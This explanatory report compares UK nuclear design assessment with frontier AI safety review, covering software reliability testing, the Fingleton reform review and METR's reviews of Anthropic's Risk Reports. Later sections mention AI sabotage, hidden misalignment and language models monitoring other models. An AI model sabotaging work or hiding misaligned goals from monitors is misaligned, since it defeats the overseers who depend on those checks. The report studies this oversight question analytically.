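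Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing cannot support extreme reliability claims, such as one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years) for aircraft software. Someone who starts with almost no opinion about the software and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as experience with similar products or mathematical proof, could not come close to justifying such claims either.

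To get more out of the available evidence, Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013), combined test results with the probability that a program contains no faults. If an assessor can justify 90% confidence that a program is fault-free, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail, however long it runs. This helps assessors predict reliability over long periods of operation, but they still need evidence to justify the 90% confidence.

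Littlewood and John Rushby had proposed a related argument in 2012 about a complex system backed up by a very simple one. Suppose the complex system fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple one contains any design fault. The chance that design faults make both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in a million. Multiplying the two numbers is safe because whether the simple system has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. The assessor's uncertainty about the two numbers may still be linked, and the simple system's hardware can break. Even so, the argument is a good reason to keep a backup simple enough for people to check thoroughly.

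### What the EPR's vendor agreed to test

EDF and Areva were unfamiliar with independent confidence building when the assessment began, and made slow progress on it. ONR expected 50,000 statistical tests of the protection system. The companies committed to at least 5,000 on representative hardware, and offered to investigate running 50,000 on a simulator as research.

By the formula, 5,000 failure-free tests would support a claimed failure probability of only about 1 in 1,100 at 99% confidence. They would give 39% confidence in the vendor's actual claim of 1 in 10,000. ONR made the unfinished test programme one of the GDA issues attached to the interim DAC.

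The companies eventually agreed to 50,000 tests on equipment representing the four divisions of the protection system. They would run 46,500 statistical tests on one division and 500 on each of the other three. The remaining 2,000 would target functions that only some of the divisions perform. The 46,500 tests on the first division slightly exceed the 46,050 needed for 99% confidence.

The inspector wrote in ONR's 2013 report that statistical tests were the only way to validate a numerical claim for a complex system. Under ONR's current guide, the case for software should depend mainly on other methods, such as analysis of the design and code, with statistical tests in support where appropriate. These positions are compatible, because the tests can check a number without showing why the software works, but the inspector gave the tests much more weight.

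For the SPPA-T2000, the vendor agreed to 500 tests and a manual review of the most important parts of the software. Here too, 500 is slightly more than the 459 tests the formula requires for the revised claim of 1 in 100. A full analysis would have been difficult because much of the code was in assembler, a low-level language, and its documentation was in German.

Even a modest claim can take a long time to test. *Case Studies in Operation Profile Based Statistical Testing* (Walker, 2024) describes an EDF Energy project that demonstrated a failure probability below 1 in 100. The testing cost about £50,000 to £70,000. Specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analysing them took about six more. The whole project took around two years, partly because of the pandemic.

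### From the interim acceptance to the DAC

ONR's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (11 November 2011) found the EPR's control and protection systems suitable for construction, provided that the vendor resolved the GDA issues. ONR issued the interim DAC in December with 31 GDA issues, six of which concerned these systems. One of the six contained nine actions left over from the Regulatory Issue.

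One action was to show that the computer platforms were different. By then the original version of the SPPA-T2000 had become obsolete, and the vendor planned to use a newer one. Only the vendor's component-by-component comparison revealed that the new version and Teleperm XS, which had different jobs, shared some hardware and software components. EDF and Areva agreed to replace parts in both platforms and not to use certain others.

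ONR also examined the power supplies and the ventilation that cooled the equipment. A failure in either could disable several systems that shared no software. In a separate part of the assessment, ONR's questions about these services led to significant changes in their design.

The inspectors then asked whether the operators' workstations could disrupt the backup protection functions. The vendor first cited electrical isolation, physical separation and independent power. Those measures would stop a short circuit from spreading but would not stop a workstation from sending a properly formed command at the wrong moment. Inspectors had to ask twice more before the vendor supplied an analysis of seven such cases, including repeated commands and commands sent to the wrong equipment. The vendor concluded that a false command would, at worst, affect one of the four divisions.

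ONR issued the DAC on 13 December 2012. It had accepted the plan for the 50,000 tests but did not yet have the results. The licensee has to complete the tests before it raises the reactor's power. The design of the non-computerised backup was also unfinished, so ONR left the licensee to establish the backup's final reliability.

ONR had a good reason to wait, since independent checks are supposed to cover the final software and the detailed design did not yet exist. But the delay means a test could fail shortly before the reactor starts, when the licensee will have a nearly complete power station and a strong incentive to argue that the failure doesn't matter. ONR can still refuse permission to raise power, and the safety case does not depend entirely on the test result because there is a backup.

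### AI components in nuclear plants

The British regulators have started to consider AI inside nuclear plants. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which regulators and nuclear companies examined two proposed uses of AI before anyone applied for permission. Both involved interpreting images with supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer.

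The participants found no fundamental reason the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR states that the report is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application. The finding covers only two uses, and the project aimed partly to speed up AI deployment. The finding is about as strong as a favourable result at the end of Step 2 of a GDA, because nobody had yet produced the detailed evidence.

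ONR and the Environment Agency don't expect the first uses of AI to have a mature method of assurance. They accept that a new technology may increase uncertainty for a time, provided that the company keeps the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They suggest that extra preventive or protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the AI system's risks better. The project's approach was to start with uses that have little autonomy and little effect on safety, and move gradually towards more demanding ones.

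*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard, explains why the usual software evidence is hard to produce for AI. Developers generally lack a full specification of how a model should behave, and it is hard to see how the model reaches its decisions. This weakens both parts of ONR's method. A company cannot test every function without a full specification to test against. An independent team can compare machine code with source code, but the source code of a machine learning system does not set out what the model learned from its data.

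Adelard therefore recommends assessing the whole system around the model, including the equipment and people that could catch its errors. It sees better prospects for using AI where the plant can tolerate an AI failure, or where people can check the output before anyone relies on it, as in some design and maintenance work. It considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a model that keeps learning in service, because the company would have to show that every possible change in the model's behaviour was safe. Most of the study therefore assumes that training stops before the model enters service.

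Neither ONR's sandbox summary nor Adelard's gives a reliability figure for AI, but ONR's software guide is a starting point because an AI model is also software. If the guide were applied to AI, a company with no robust justification could claim only that its model fails no more than about 3 times in 10. The company could still use the model in a helpful role, but other equipment would have to provide nearly all the protection.

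A simpler protective layer can greatly reduce what a company has to prove about its AI. Suppose an AI system guides a crane, and the company wants dangerous movements to occur in no more than 1 in 100,000 operations. Showing this by testing the AI alone would take about 460,000 failure-free trials at 99% confidence. If the company adds a mechanical stop that fails once in 1,000 demands and does not depend on the AI, it only has to show that the AI fails in no more than 1 in 100 operations. That takes 459 failure-free trials at the same confidence. Engineers can establish the stop's reliability from its design and from records of similar devices.

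This works because it is easy to define the danger, which is the crane passing a certain point. A simple device could not tell whether an image-recognition system had missed a crack in a pipe. In such cases a company might use a second AI model or a human supervisor as the other layer. Two models trained on similar images may miss the same cracks, so by the reasoning in the EPR case the company could not simply multiply their failure rates. The same would apply to a frontier AI developer that used one language model to monitor another. Adelard also raises a different difficulty with human supervisors, who have to recognise that the AI is going wrong, and understand how, in time to act.

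## Has the process been worth its time and cost, and how is it being changed?

GDA has found weaknesses in reactor designs before construction, but nobody can yet show that the benefits have exceeded the cost. Four designs have completed it, and only one has reached construction in Britain. Ministers now want faster decisions, and they commissioned a review of nuclear regulation from John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) concluded that the whole system needed a "radical reset", and the regulators have since set out to cut design assessment to two years.

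### How long the reviews took and what they cost

| Design | Time from start to acceptance | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | Just over 5 years | Two reactors under construction at Hinkley Point C; two more planned at Sizewell C |
| AP1000 | Nearly 10 years, including a pause from 2011 to 2014 | Toshiba abandoned the Moorside project in 2018 |
| UK ABWR | Nearly 5 years, 4 of them technical assessment | Hitachi suspended the Wylfa project in January 2019 and later withdrew |
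| UK HPR1000 | About 5 years | Proposed for Bradwell in Essex; no construction |

In March 2026, the two EPRs at Hinkley Point C were still the only nuclear plants under construction in the UK, according to *UK Says Ambitious Reforms Will See Nuclear Projects Built ‘Faster And Cheaper’* (Dalton, 2026).

The regulators' charges are small compared with the cost of building a nuclear power station. In January 2024, EDF estimated that Hinkley Point C would cost £31 billion to £35 billion in 2015 prices. Westinghouse paid £11.5 million for the closing phase of the AP1000 assessment, and even ten times that amount would be less than 0.4% of Hinkley Point C's estimated cost.

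A vendor's own spending is larger and hard to separate from the ordinary cost of designing a reactor. Government grants give a rough idea of the scale. Holtec received about £30 million and GE Hitachi about £33.6 million towards developing their designs and taking them into GDA. Both companies stopped after Step 2.

Delay can cost much more than fees, depending on when it happens. If a developer pays 8% a year on the money it has spent, an extra year of review after £50 million of design work costs £4 million in interest, plus wages. At the same rate, a year's stoppage at a half-built station that has already cost £10 billion adds £800 million in interest alone. A long GDA could pay for itself by preventing one serious stoppage during construction, but it also postpones the electricity and gives investors and ministers more time to change their minds.

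### Evidence that GDA improves reactors

There is no operating record against which to check ONR's judgement, because no reactor that has been through GDA has started up in Britain. EPRs are running in China, Finland and France, but none is the version ONR accepted. Even decades of safe operation at Hinkley Point C would provide little evidence about accidents that should happen less than once in 100,000 years.

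The changes to the EPR are the best available evidence. Most of the detail comes from ONR (2024), the regulator's review of its own influence on the design. EDF and Areva had planned to wrap the main reactor components in fibrous insulation. If a pipe burst, the escaping water could tear fibres loose, which could then collect in the fuel or clog the filters through which cooling water recirculates. ONR pointed out that Sizewell B mostly used metal foil instead. NNB GenCo, the EDF company building Hinkley Point C, eventually replaced almost all the fibrous material.

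EDF's newer EPR2, intended for France, also minimises fibre. ONR does not regulate that reactor, so the choice suggests the designers now see a benefit in the change, although the French regulator may also have wanted it. ONR also expects future EPRs to keep an extra length of straight pipe that reduces the number of welds inspectors cannot fully examine.

Other changes dealt with gaps in the vendor's analysis:

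- EDF and Areva had left some leaks from the spent fuel pool's cooling and purification systems out of the analysis, arguing that the parts were too unlikely to fail. ONR asked what would happen if they did. Separate work on openings in the pool structure led NNB GenCo to add second barriers against leaks.
- The design had no equipment to detect whether someone had left a fire door open between safety compartments. The vendor added door monitoring, which brought the design into line with the EPR in Finland.

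These examples come from ONR's assessment of its own work. They show that ONR found problems worth fixing before construction, when they were easier to fix. They don't show how much risk the changes removed, or whether EDF would have found the same problems without ONR.

### Did British regulation force 7,000 design changes?

The best-known complaint about GDA comes from Hinkley Point C. In January 2024, while announcing higher costs and further delay, NNB GenCo said it had adapted the EPR to British regulations with "7,000 design changes, adding 35% more steel and 25% more concrete", but it did not name ONR. According to a rebuttal by ONR (2024), The Times wrote in September that ONR had forced the changes on the developers.

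ONR had already replied briefly in its *Hinkley Point C project update* (2024), saying that GDA had produced a small number of significant modifications by 2012 and that later changes came from the Fukushima accident, international expectations and other EPR projects. ONR then tried to find out what the 7,000 changes were.

It never obtained a full list. ONR believes that about 5,000 changes date from the basic design phase between 2014 and 2018, and another 2,000 from the detailed design phase, which began in 2019. If so, NNB GenCo made all of them after the GDA had ended. Many were probably minor, since the company's lowest category consists mostly of changes to documents. Only 7% of the changes in the detailed phase were in the top category, which would be about 140 of the 2,000. That category also includes changes that were expensive but had nothing to do with nuclear safety.

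One decision in GDA can lead to hundreds of later changes, so the 82 changes that EDF and Areva proposed during GDA, about 1% of the 7,000, may understate how much of the trouble it caused. The clearest example is the non-computerised backup for the EPR's protection software. Fingleton reports that it needed 76 more equipment cabinets for each reactor and control panels twice the size. The cabinets gave off heat, so the plant needed more air conditioning, which took up more floor space in the safeguard buildings, which house safety equipment. Designing the backup took over a decade, and the extra equipment and larger buildings added hundreds of millions of pounds to the cost.

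The claim about concrete is easier to check. NNB GenCo told ONR that the main civil works contract needed about 21% more concrete than the company had estimated in 2010. ONR calculates that the building changes agreed in GDA account for less than 5% of the concrete and steel in that contract, so they explain less than a third of the growth. Much of the rest probably came from the ground conditions in Somerset, new buildings for the site, and EDF's own improvements. ONR could not find a like-for-like comparison with Flamanville, the French plant that EDF based the design on.

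GDA therefore probably caused a minority of the changes and of the extra material, but some of the most expensive changes started there. It is a poor explanation for the overrun, because EDF committed to building the station on a budget of £18 billion in 2016, nearly four years after the GDA had ended. EDF already knew about the backup by then, so the backup could have contributed to the overrun only if EDF had underestimated its cost.

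EDF did underestimate it, and ONR accepts that the changes took more effort than the companies expected. This shows a drawback of early review. A safety measure is cheapest to add at the design stage, but cost estimates are also least reliable then. A vendor can agree to a measure that looks reasonable at £50 million and later find that it costs £500 million.

### Was the backup worth the money?

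The answer depends mainly on how likely the two computer systems are to fail together. Suppose the backup costs £500 million, the plant needs its protection system once a year, and a failure causes an accident that does £100 billion of harm. Two reactors run for 60 years, which makes 120 reactor-years. If q is the chance that both computer systems fail when needed, the expected harm is

q × £100 billion × 120 = q × £12,000 billion.

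If the two related platforms deserve no more trust than one good computer system, q is about 1 in 10,000, and a perfect backup would avert £1.2 billion of harm, easily making it worth £500 million. If q is 1 in a million, the backup would avert only £12 million, and even a tenfold allowance for gross disproportion would not justify spending £500 million. These figures are invented, and not every failure would cause such a large accident. But they show how two competent engineers could reach opposite conclusions about the same backup because they disagree about a number that nobody can measure directly.

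Another reason ONR gives for keeping it is that a system without software would still work after a cyber-attack on the computers. ONR says this benefit has become significant since GDA and would be a compelling reason by itself.

EDF and Areva never argued that this or any other change was grossly disproportionate, which ONR sees as support for its view that the changes were reasonable. But Fingleton found that companies often add a safety measure because they expect a dispute with the regulator to cost more than the measure. Both explanations could apply to EDF, so its silence is weak evidence of whether the changes were reasonable.

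ONR also says GDA identified the main changes early. This is only partly true, because GDA identified the problems but left much of the redesign until later. During GDA, ONR asked what would happen if the ventilation failed, but NNB GenCo did not set up a team to solve the problem until 2015 and submitted its final change to the insulation in 2020.

The design is still changing during construction. In June 2026 ONR inspected how NNB GenCo tracks design changes during installation and commissioning, and rated the arrangements Green, which means no formal action (ONR, *Hinkley Point C*, 2026).

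### What the 2025 review found

Fingleton's review covers civil and defence nuclear work, including planning law, wildlife rules and submarines. He does not propose abolishing GDA, and he thinks Britain's sampling approach and goal-setting law suit greater cooperation with other regulators. He objects mainly to how companies and regulators apply the ALARP test. He compares it to a ratchet because each round can push risks and doses lower, long after further cuts have stopped doing noticeable good.

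ONR's radiation targets are his clearest example. Under the standard model of radiation risk, each sievert of dose adds about 5% to a person's chance of dying from cancer, and smaller doses add proportionately less. ONR's Basic Safety Objective for people outside the site starts from a risk of death of 1 in a million a year:

0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

The average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. ONR's predecessor lowered some of the dose objectives in 2006 because the industry's average doses had fallen. By ONR's own account, the estimates of risk had not changed significantly. This creates a ratchet, in which good performance becomes the new minimum standard whether or not the old standard put anyone in danger.

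Defenders of the targets reply that inspectors use them only to decide when to stop pressing for improvements. Fingleton says that companies and regulators treat them as requirements in practice. The comparison with natural radiation also has limits, because people can reasonably object to a risk that a company imposes on them even if they face a larger one from natural sources. But the comparison shows that reducing the dose further would bring very little benefit.

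Two of Fingleton's case studies come from the GDA of the UK ABWR. The reactor's spent fuel pool was high in the building, as is normal for a boiling water reactor. Some inspectors objected to lifting heavy loads that high, citing Sizewell B, which limits lifts to 30 centimetres but has a very different layout. Their suggestions included a ramp that would have required a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after Hitachi-GE spent significant time and money defending it.

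In the other case, Hitachi-GE added expensive filters to the ventilation. Fingleton puts the benefit at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the filters would reduce a person's risk of fatal cancer by about 1 in 200 million for each year of exposure. He offers the case as an example of a company doing too much to satisfy a regulator, and doesn't say that ONR demanded the filters.

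Companies can also guess wrongly about what a regulator wants. One told Fingleton that it had rejected a modular manufacturing method that could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike it, but the regulator said nobody had asked. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for less demanding earthquake protection on a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months.

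Fingleton wanted people to speak freely, so he does not cite the evidence behind these cases, and outsiders cannot check them. People also chose these examples to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how often it happens.

### The length of safety cases

Fingleton found that approvals for nuclear projects often generate tens of thousands of pages. He warns that safety cases and environmental assessments may not serve their purpose because "no single person can read and understand them". Companies hire consultants to write the documents and regulators hire other consultants to read them, so the people who run the plant may not understand their own safety argument.

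He draws on Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The inquiry found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had produced a large document without doing the thinking it was supposed to record. They missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, partly because they assumed from the start that it was safe.

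This is a good argument against long safety cases that nobody uses, but it doesn't follow that short ones are better. A page limit could encourage a company to leave out awkward evidence. The important thing is that an engineer can trace a claim to its evidence, which is possible even in a long case if it is well organised.

### The recommendations and the government's response

Fingleton made 47 recommendations. These would affect design assessment most.

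| Recommendation | Proposed change | Fingleton's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Create a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to make the main decisions across safety, environment and planning | End of 2027 |
| 3 | Make ONR the default lead regulator until then | March 2026 |
| 5 | Shorten safety cases and return them to the operator's use | March 2026 |
| 6 | Have the government define how much nuclear risk is tolerable | June 2026 |
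| 7 | Revise the regulators' numerical targets and guidance | June 2026 |
| 8 | Replace the gross disproportion test with proportionality | June 2026 |
| 42 | Decide on new designs within two years, making more use of foreign reviews | June 2026 |

Recommendation 7 would also leave companies, not regulators, to identify the relevant good practice for a design. According to Fingleton, the newest plant now tends to set the standard for the next one. Such changes could appear in ONR's revised Safety Assessment Principles, due in December 2026.

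Recommendation 8 would change the law behind ALARP. Fingleton says the case law is inconsistent and quotes a Supreme Court judge, Lord Mance, who called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". In the earlier made-up example, a gross disproportion factor of 5 obliged the vendor to install a £20 million backup that averted £5.4 million of expected harm. If proportionality required only measures whose benefit at least matched their cost, the vendor could leave the backup out. Fingleton's test would also weigh things such as the nature of the hazard and the number of people at risk, so the result might be less simple.

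Ministers accepted in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published on 13 March, that the system had become "fragmented, overly cautious and too slow". In HM Treasury's *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry* (2026), the Chancellor promised to implement the measures by December 2027. The lawyer Alex Minhinick, in *Building our nuclear nation*, describes the government's commitment more cautiously, as accepting the principle of all 47 recommendations.

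ONR began acting as lead regulator soon afterwards and brought the heads of the other regulators together to discuss terms of reference. The arrangement is modelled on a group of six organisations at the Sellafield nuclear site, whose senior staff have met quarterly since 2014 to remove obstacles to the site's clean-up. The new Commission needs legislation and is meant to be fully working by summer 2028, according to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity*. That is at least six months after Fingleton's deadline. ONR also expects the new approach to safety cases to be fully in use by mid-2027.

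In September 2026 ONR and the Environment Agency wrote to the Chancellor about their progress on the reforms. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported that ONR had published revised guidance on safety cases and set up a forum for chief executives to discuss the causes of unnecessary delay. ONR was also making GDA more flexible. The Environment Agency warned that finding enough nuclear experts for both the reforms and its existing work would be critical.

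Much of this was new committees, guidance and plans, which are necessary but don't yet make reviews faster. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank that campaigns for economic growth, judged that month that there had been significant progress on 10 of the 47 recommendations.

### Can a GDA take two years?

Fingleton wants a decision on a design within two years and a site licence within one more. The regulators have adopted the two-year target, but it excludes Step 1, the preparatory step. If Step 1 still takes a year, the whole process will take about three years instead of about four, which is a quarter less. The technical assessment alone would be a third shorter. Comparing the old four years with the new two-year target overstates the saving as half, because only the four years include Step 1.

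It would still be much faster than any assessment the regulators have done. The technical assessment of the UK ABWR took about four years. Steps 2 and 3 of the Rolls-Royce assessment began in April 2023 and will have lasted at least 46 months when the Environment Agency opens its planned consultation in February 2027.

Where the regulators save time matters more than how much they save. Inspectors can do the same work with less waiting if vendors arrive with finished documents and a stable design, but they will miss more errors if they read less. For example, halving a random sample from 30 calculations to 15 raises the chance of missing an error that affects one in ten calculations from about 4% to about 21%. A deadline alone doesn't determine which will happen, and the pressure to read less will be greatest when a vendor submits its documents late.

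### Relying on other countries' regulators

The other way to save time is to reuse foreign regulators' work. In May 2026 the British regulators published a policy on using international regulators' judgements alongside their updated framework, according to ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026). Fingleton wants to go further and have the government direct ONR to make the most of approvals from trusted regulators, with a strong presumption that it will concentrate on national and site-specific risks.

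X-energy's Xe-100 will be an early test of how much ONR can use American work. In 2025, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began reviewing an application to build four of these reactors in Texas, so ONR should have detailed material to draw on. Fingleton acknowledges that American applications do not transfer directly to GDA, because the NRC has traditionally checked designs against specific rules and the two countries have different requirements for waste and the environment. But if the NRC has carefully checked a computer model of the fuel, British inspectors may gain little by checking it again from scratch.

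Export licences can slow this sharing. ONR told Fingleton that it had waited two years for a licence to work with the NRC, and more than 12 months for one to work with the Canadian regulator. The wait for the NRC licence alone would take up the entire target time for a GDA.

Relying on another regulator's conclusions also reduces safety. Suppose two regulators each find 80% of the serious faults in a design. If they work independently, only 4% of the serious faults get past both, compared with 20% if one accepts the other's conclusions. Real regulators use similar methods and would often miss the same faults, so the loss from relying on each other would be smaller, but not zero. The NRC had certified the AP1000, but ONR still found that Westinghouse had not justified an important assumption about its passive cooling, and later found evidence of a potential breach of an American design code.

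Foreign standards can also change. In May 2025 the US president ordered the NRC to reform, and Fingleton reads this as a sign that the United States intends to move away from the standard model of radiation risk and from keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. An NRC approval granted in 2028 might therefore rest on a different standard from one granted in 2018, and ONR would have to check which standard the NRC had applied before relying on it.

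### The case against loosening, and the reply

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf criticise this wider movement in *Fission for Algorithms*, published in November 2025 by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. They argue that governments are weakening nuclear safety to supply electricity for AI data centres, and using the idea of an AI race to justify it. They mainly criticise American policy, but some of their objections also apply to Britain. Fingleton cites demand from data centres as one reason to build more nuclear power.

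One objection to the political pressure for faster approval is that many of the new small reactors have little or no operating experience, which is a reason to examine them more closely. Guerra and Khlaaf also object to using language models to write licensing documents, because licensing is a process of working out whether a plant is safe, and the documents only record it. A model could produce a convincing safety argument that no engineer had thought through. Fingleton, by contrast, recommends that experts use AI tools for hazard identification and safety cases. The Nimrod case supports Guerra and Khlaaf, since it shows what can happen when people write a safety case without working out whether the system is safe.

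A second concern is the regulators' independence. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?*, an analysis by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, identifies a tension between ministers setting the direction and regulators making independent decisions, which the courts may eventually have to resolve. Fingleton says nobody outside ONR should intervene in its safety decisions. But his proposed Commission would have a secondary duty to promote speed and cost-effectiveness, and an inspector who wants another six months would have to argue against that duty.

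Fingleton says he does not intend to weaken nuclear safety and expects simpler processes to improve it. This is plausible for duplicated paperwork but harder to believe of the gross disproportion test, because replacing it would let companies leave out some safety measures that the law now requires. Those measures may be poor value, but the argument for leaving them out should be that the money or time would do more good elsewhere.

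Fingleton also argues that approving reactors too slowly does harm. He estimates that one of Hinkley Point C's reactors will generate about 12 terawatt-hours a year, which could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions from burning gas. Gas also harms people's health through air pollution. An ONR inspector deciding whether a reactor needs another pump can consider the risk of approving the design too quickly, but not these harms from delay. Fingleton therefore wants the government to consider them when deciding how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

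Faster assessment brings these benefits only if the assessment is what delays the power station. It wasn't the main delay at Hinkley Point C, where EDF took almost four years after the DAC to commit to construction. Hitachi suspended the Wylfa project 13 months after ONR had accepted its reactor, because the company and the government could not agree on financing. A shorter GDA might have let both companies start negotiating from a firmer position, but they would still have needed to finance the power stations.

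## Who reviews frontier AI safety protocols today, and what can the reviewers refuse?

Frontier AI developers write their own safety protocols, judge whether they have met them, and mostly choose their outside reviewers. As of late 2026, those reviewers can publish criticism, but developers don't need their approval to release a model. The European Commission has the strongest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that ignores its request to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU.

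The arrangements differ in who writes the document, who reads it, what standard the readers apply, what the public sees and who can stop the developer.

### The companies' own rules

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a stated date and addresses four dangers: existing types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, sabotage by AI systems with harmful goals, and AI that greatly speeds up research, especially AI research.

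Anthropic's own specialists write the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies already create.

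Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August looks a lot like a safety case. In its section on sabotage, it argues for eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. One is that severe, hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment existed, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

A reviewer has to establish what such words mean. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 70%, the remaining chance of catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2.3%, more than seven times as high. These percentages are invented, but two people who agree on the words could easily differ by that much in their estimates of the risk.

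Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if it has concluded that a model in the report crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge that conclusion for themselves. Anthropic's leaders, board or trust decide whether the public version leaves out that much. The trust can also request a review on its own initiative, and it must approve the reviewers.

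The written terms for a full review are good. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and they can criticise its reasoning and its redactions as long as they don't disclose confidential information. But the policy does not oblige Anthropic to act on their comments.

Anthropic also writes the standard, and it revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside review, such as the one in April that gave the trust its powers over reviews and reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). By August, Anthropic had also updated the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. These updates may have been sensible corrections, but a nuclear vendor cannot edit ONR's Safety Assessment Principles while ONR is assessing its reactor.

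Anthropic promises less in version 3, the current generation of its policy, than it did in earlier ones. It used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. It now presents its most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because if a careful company stopped alone, careless ones might take the lead. If Anthropic clearly leads the field, it still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

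*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that the Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. It considers it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow, but raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

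*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a similar system at OpenAI. The company tracks what its models can do in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. Staff report on capabilities and safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as the framework requires.

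In September 2026, OpenAI also published the paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It makes sense to require a safety case for training, because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave this reason in January 2025 when it argued that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. A safety case for training would still need a reviewer with the authority to reject it.

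### What METR disputed at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk documents since 2025, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research show what an outside reviewer can and can't achieve.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The company gave METR unpublished material, and METR also used confidential information from an earlier review.

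On 8 May, about three months after the model's release, METR (2026) published two versions of its review. The original dealt with the report as METR first received it. The update, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text, but METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

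METR's review found a weak argument, and Anthropic planned changes to the document. But METR could only publish its objection, whereas in GDA an objection like this would hold up acceptance until the vendor resolved it.

METR was more favourable about Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. Anthropic shared an unredacted version with METR and then, on 3 March, a revised one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR's rejection of the argument about automated research is more informative because METR does not object to everything it reads.

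Anthropic gave METR much more access for the next round. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw a private version of the August Risk Report and a lot of other unpublished data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), they agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

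The policy's definition of "dramatic acceleration" shows why such thresholds are hard to apply. The definition is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities progressing at double the earlier rate, and finds it plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase. In the policy's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in a year. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9²).

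METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In Anthropic's example, that range corresponds to gains of about 17-fold (9^1.3) to 729-fold (9³), and the threshold falls within it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

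Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. McCandlish said it was proprietary and could help competitors. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. ONR also sees evidence that the public doesn't, but unlike METR, it then makes a decision that the vendor needs.

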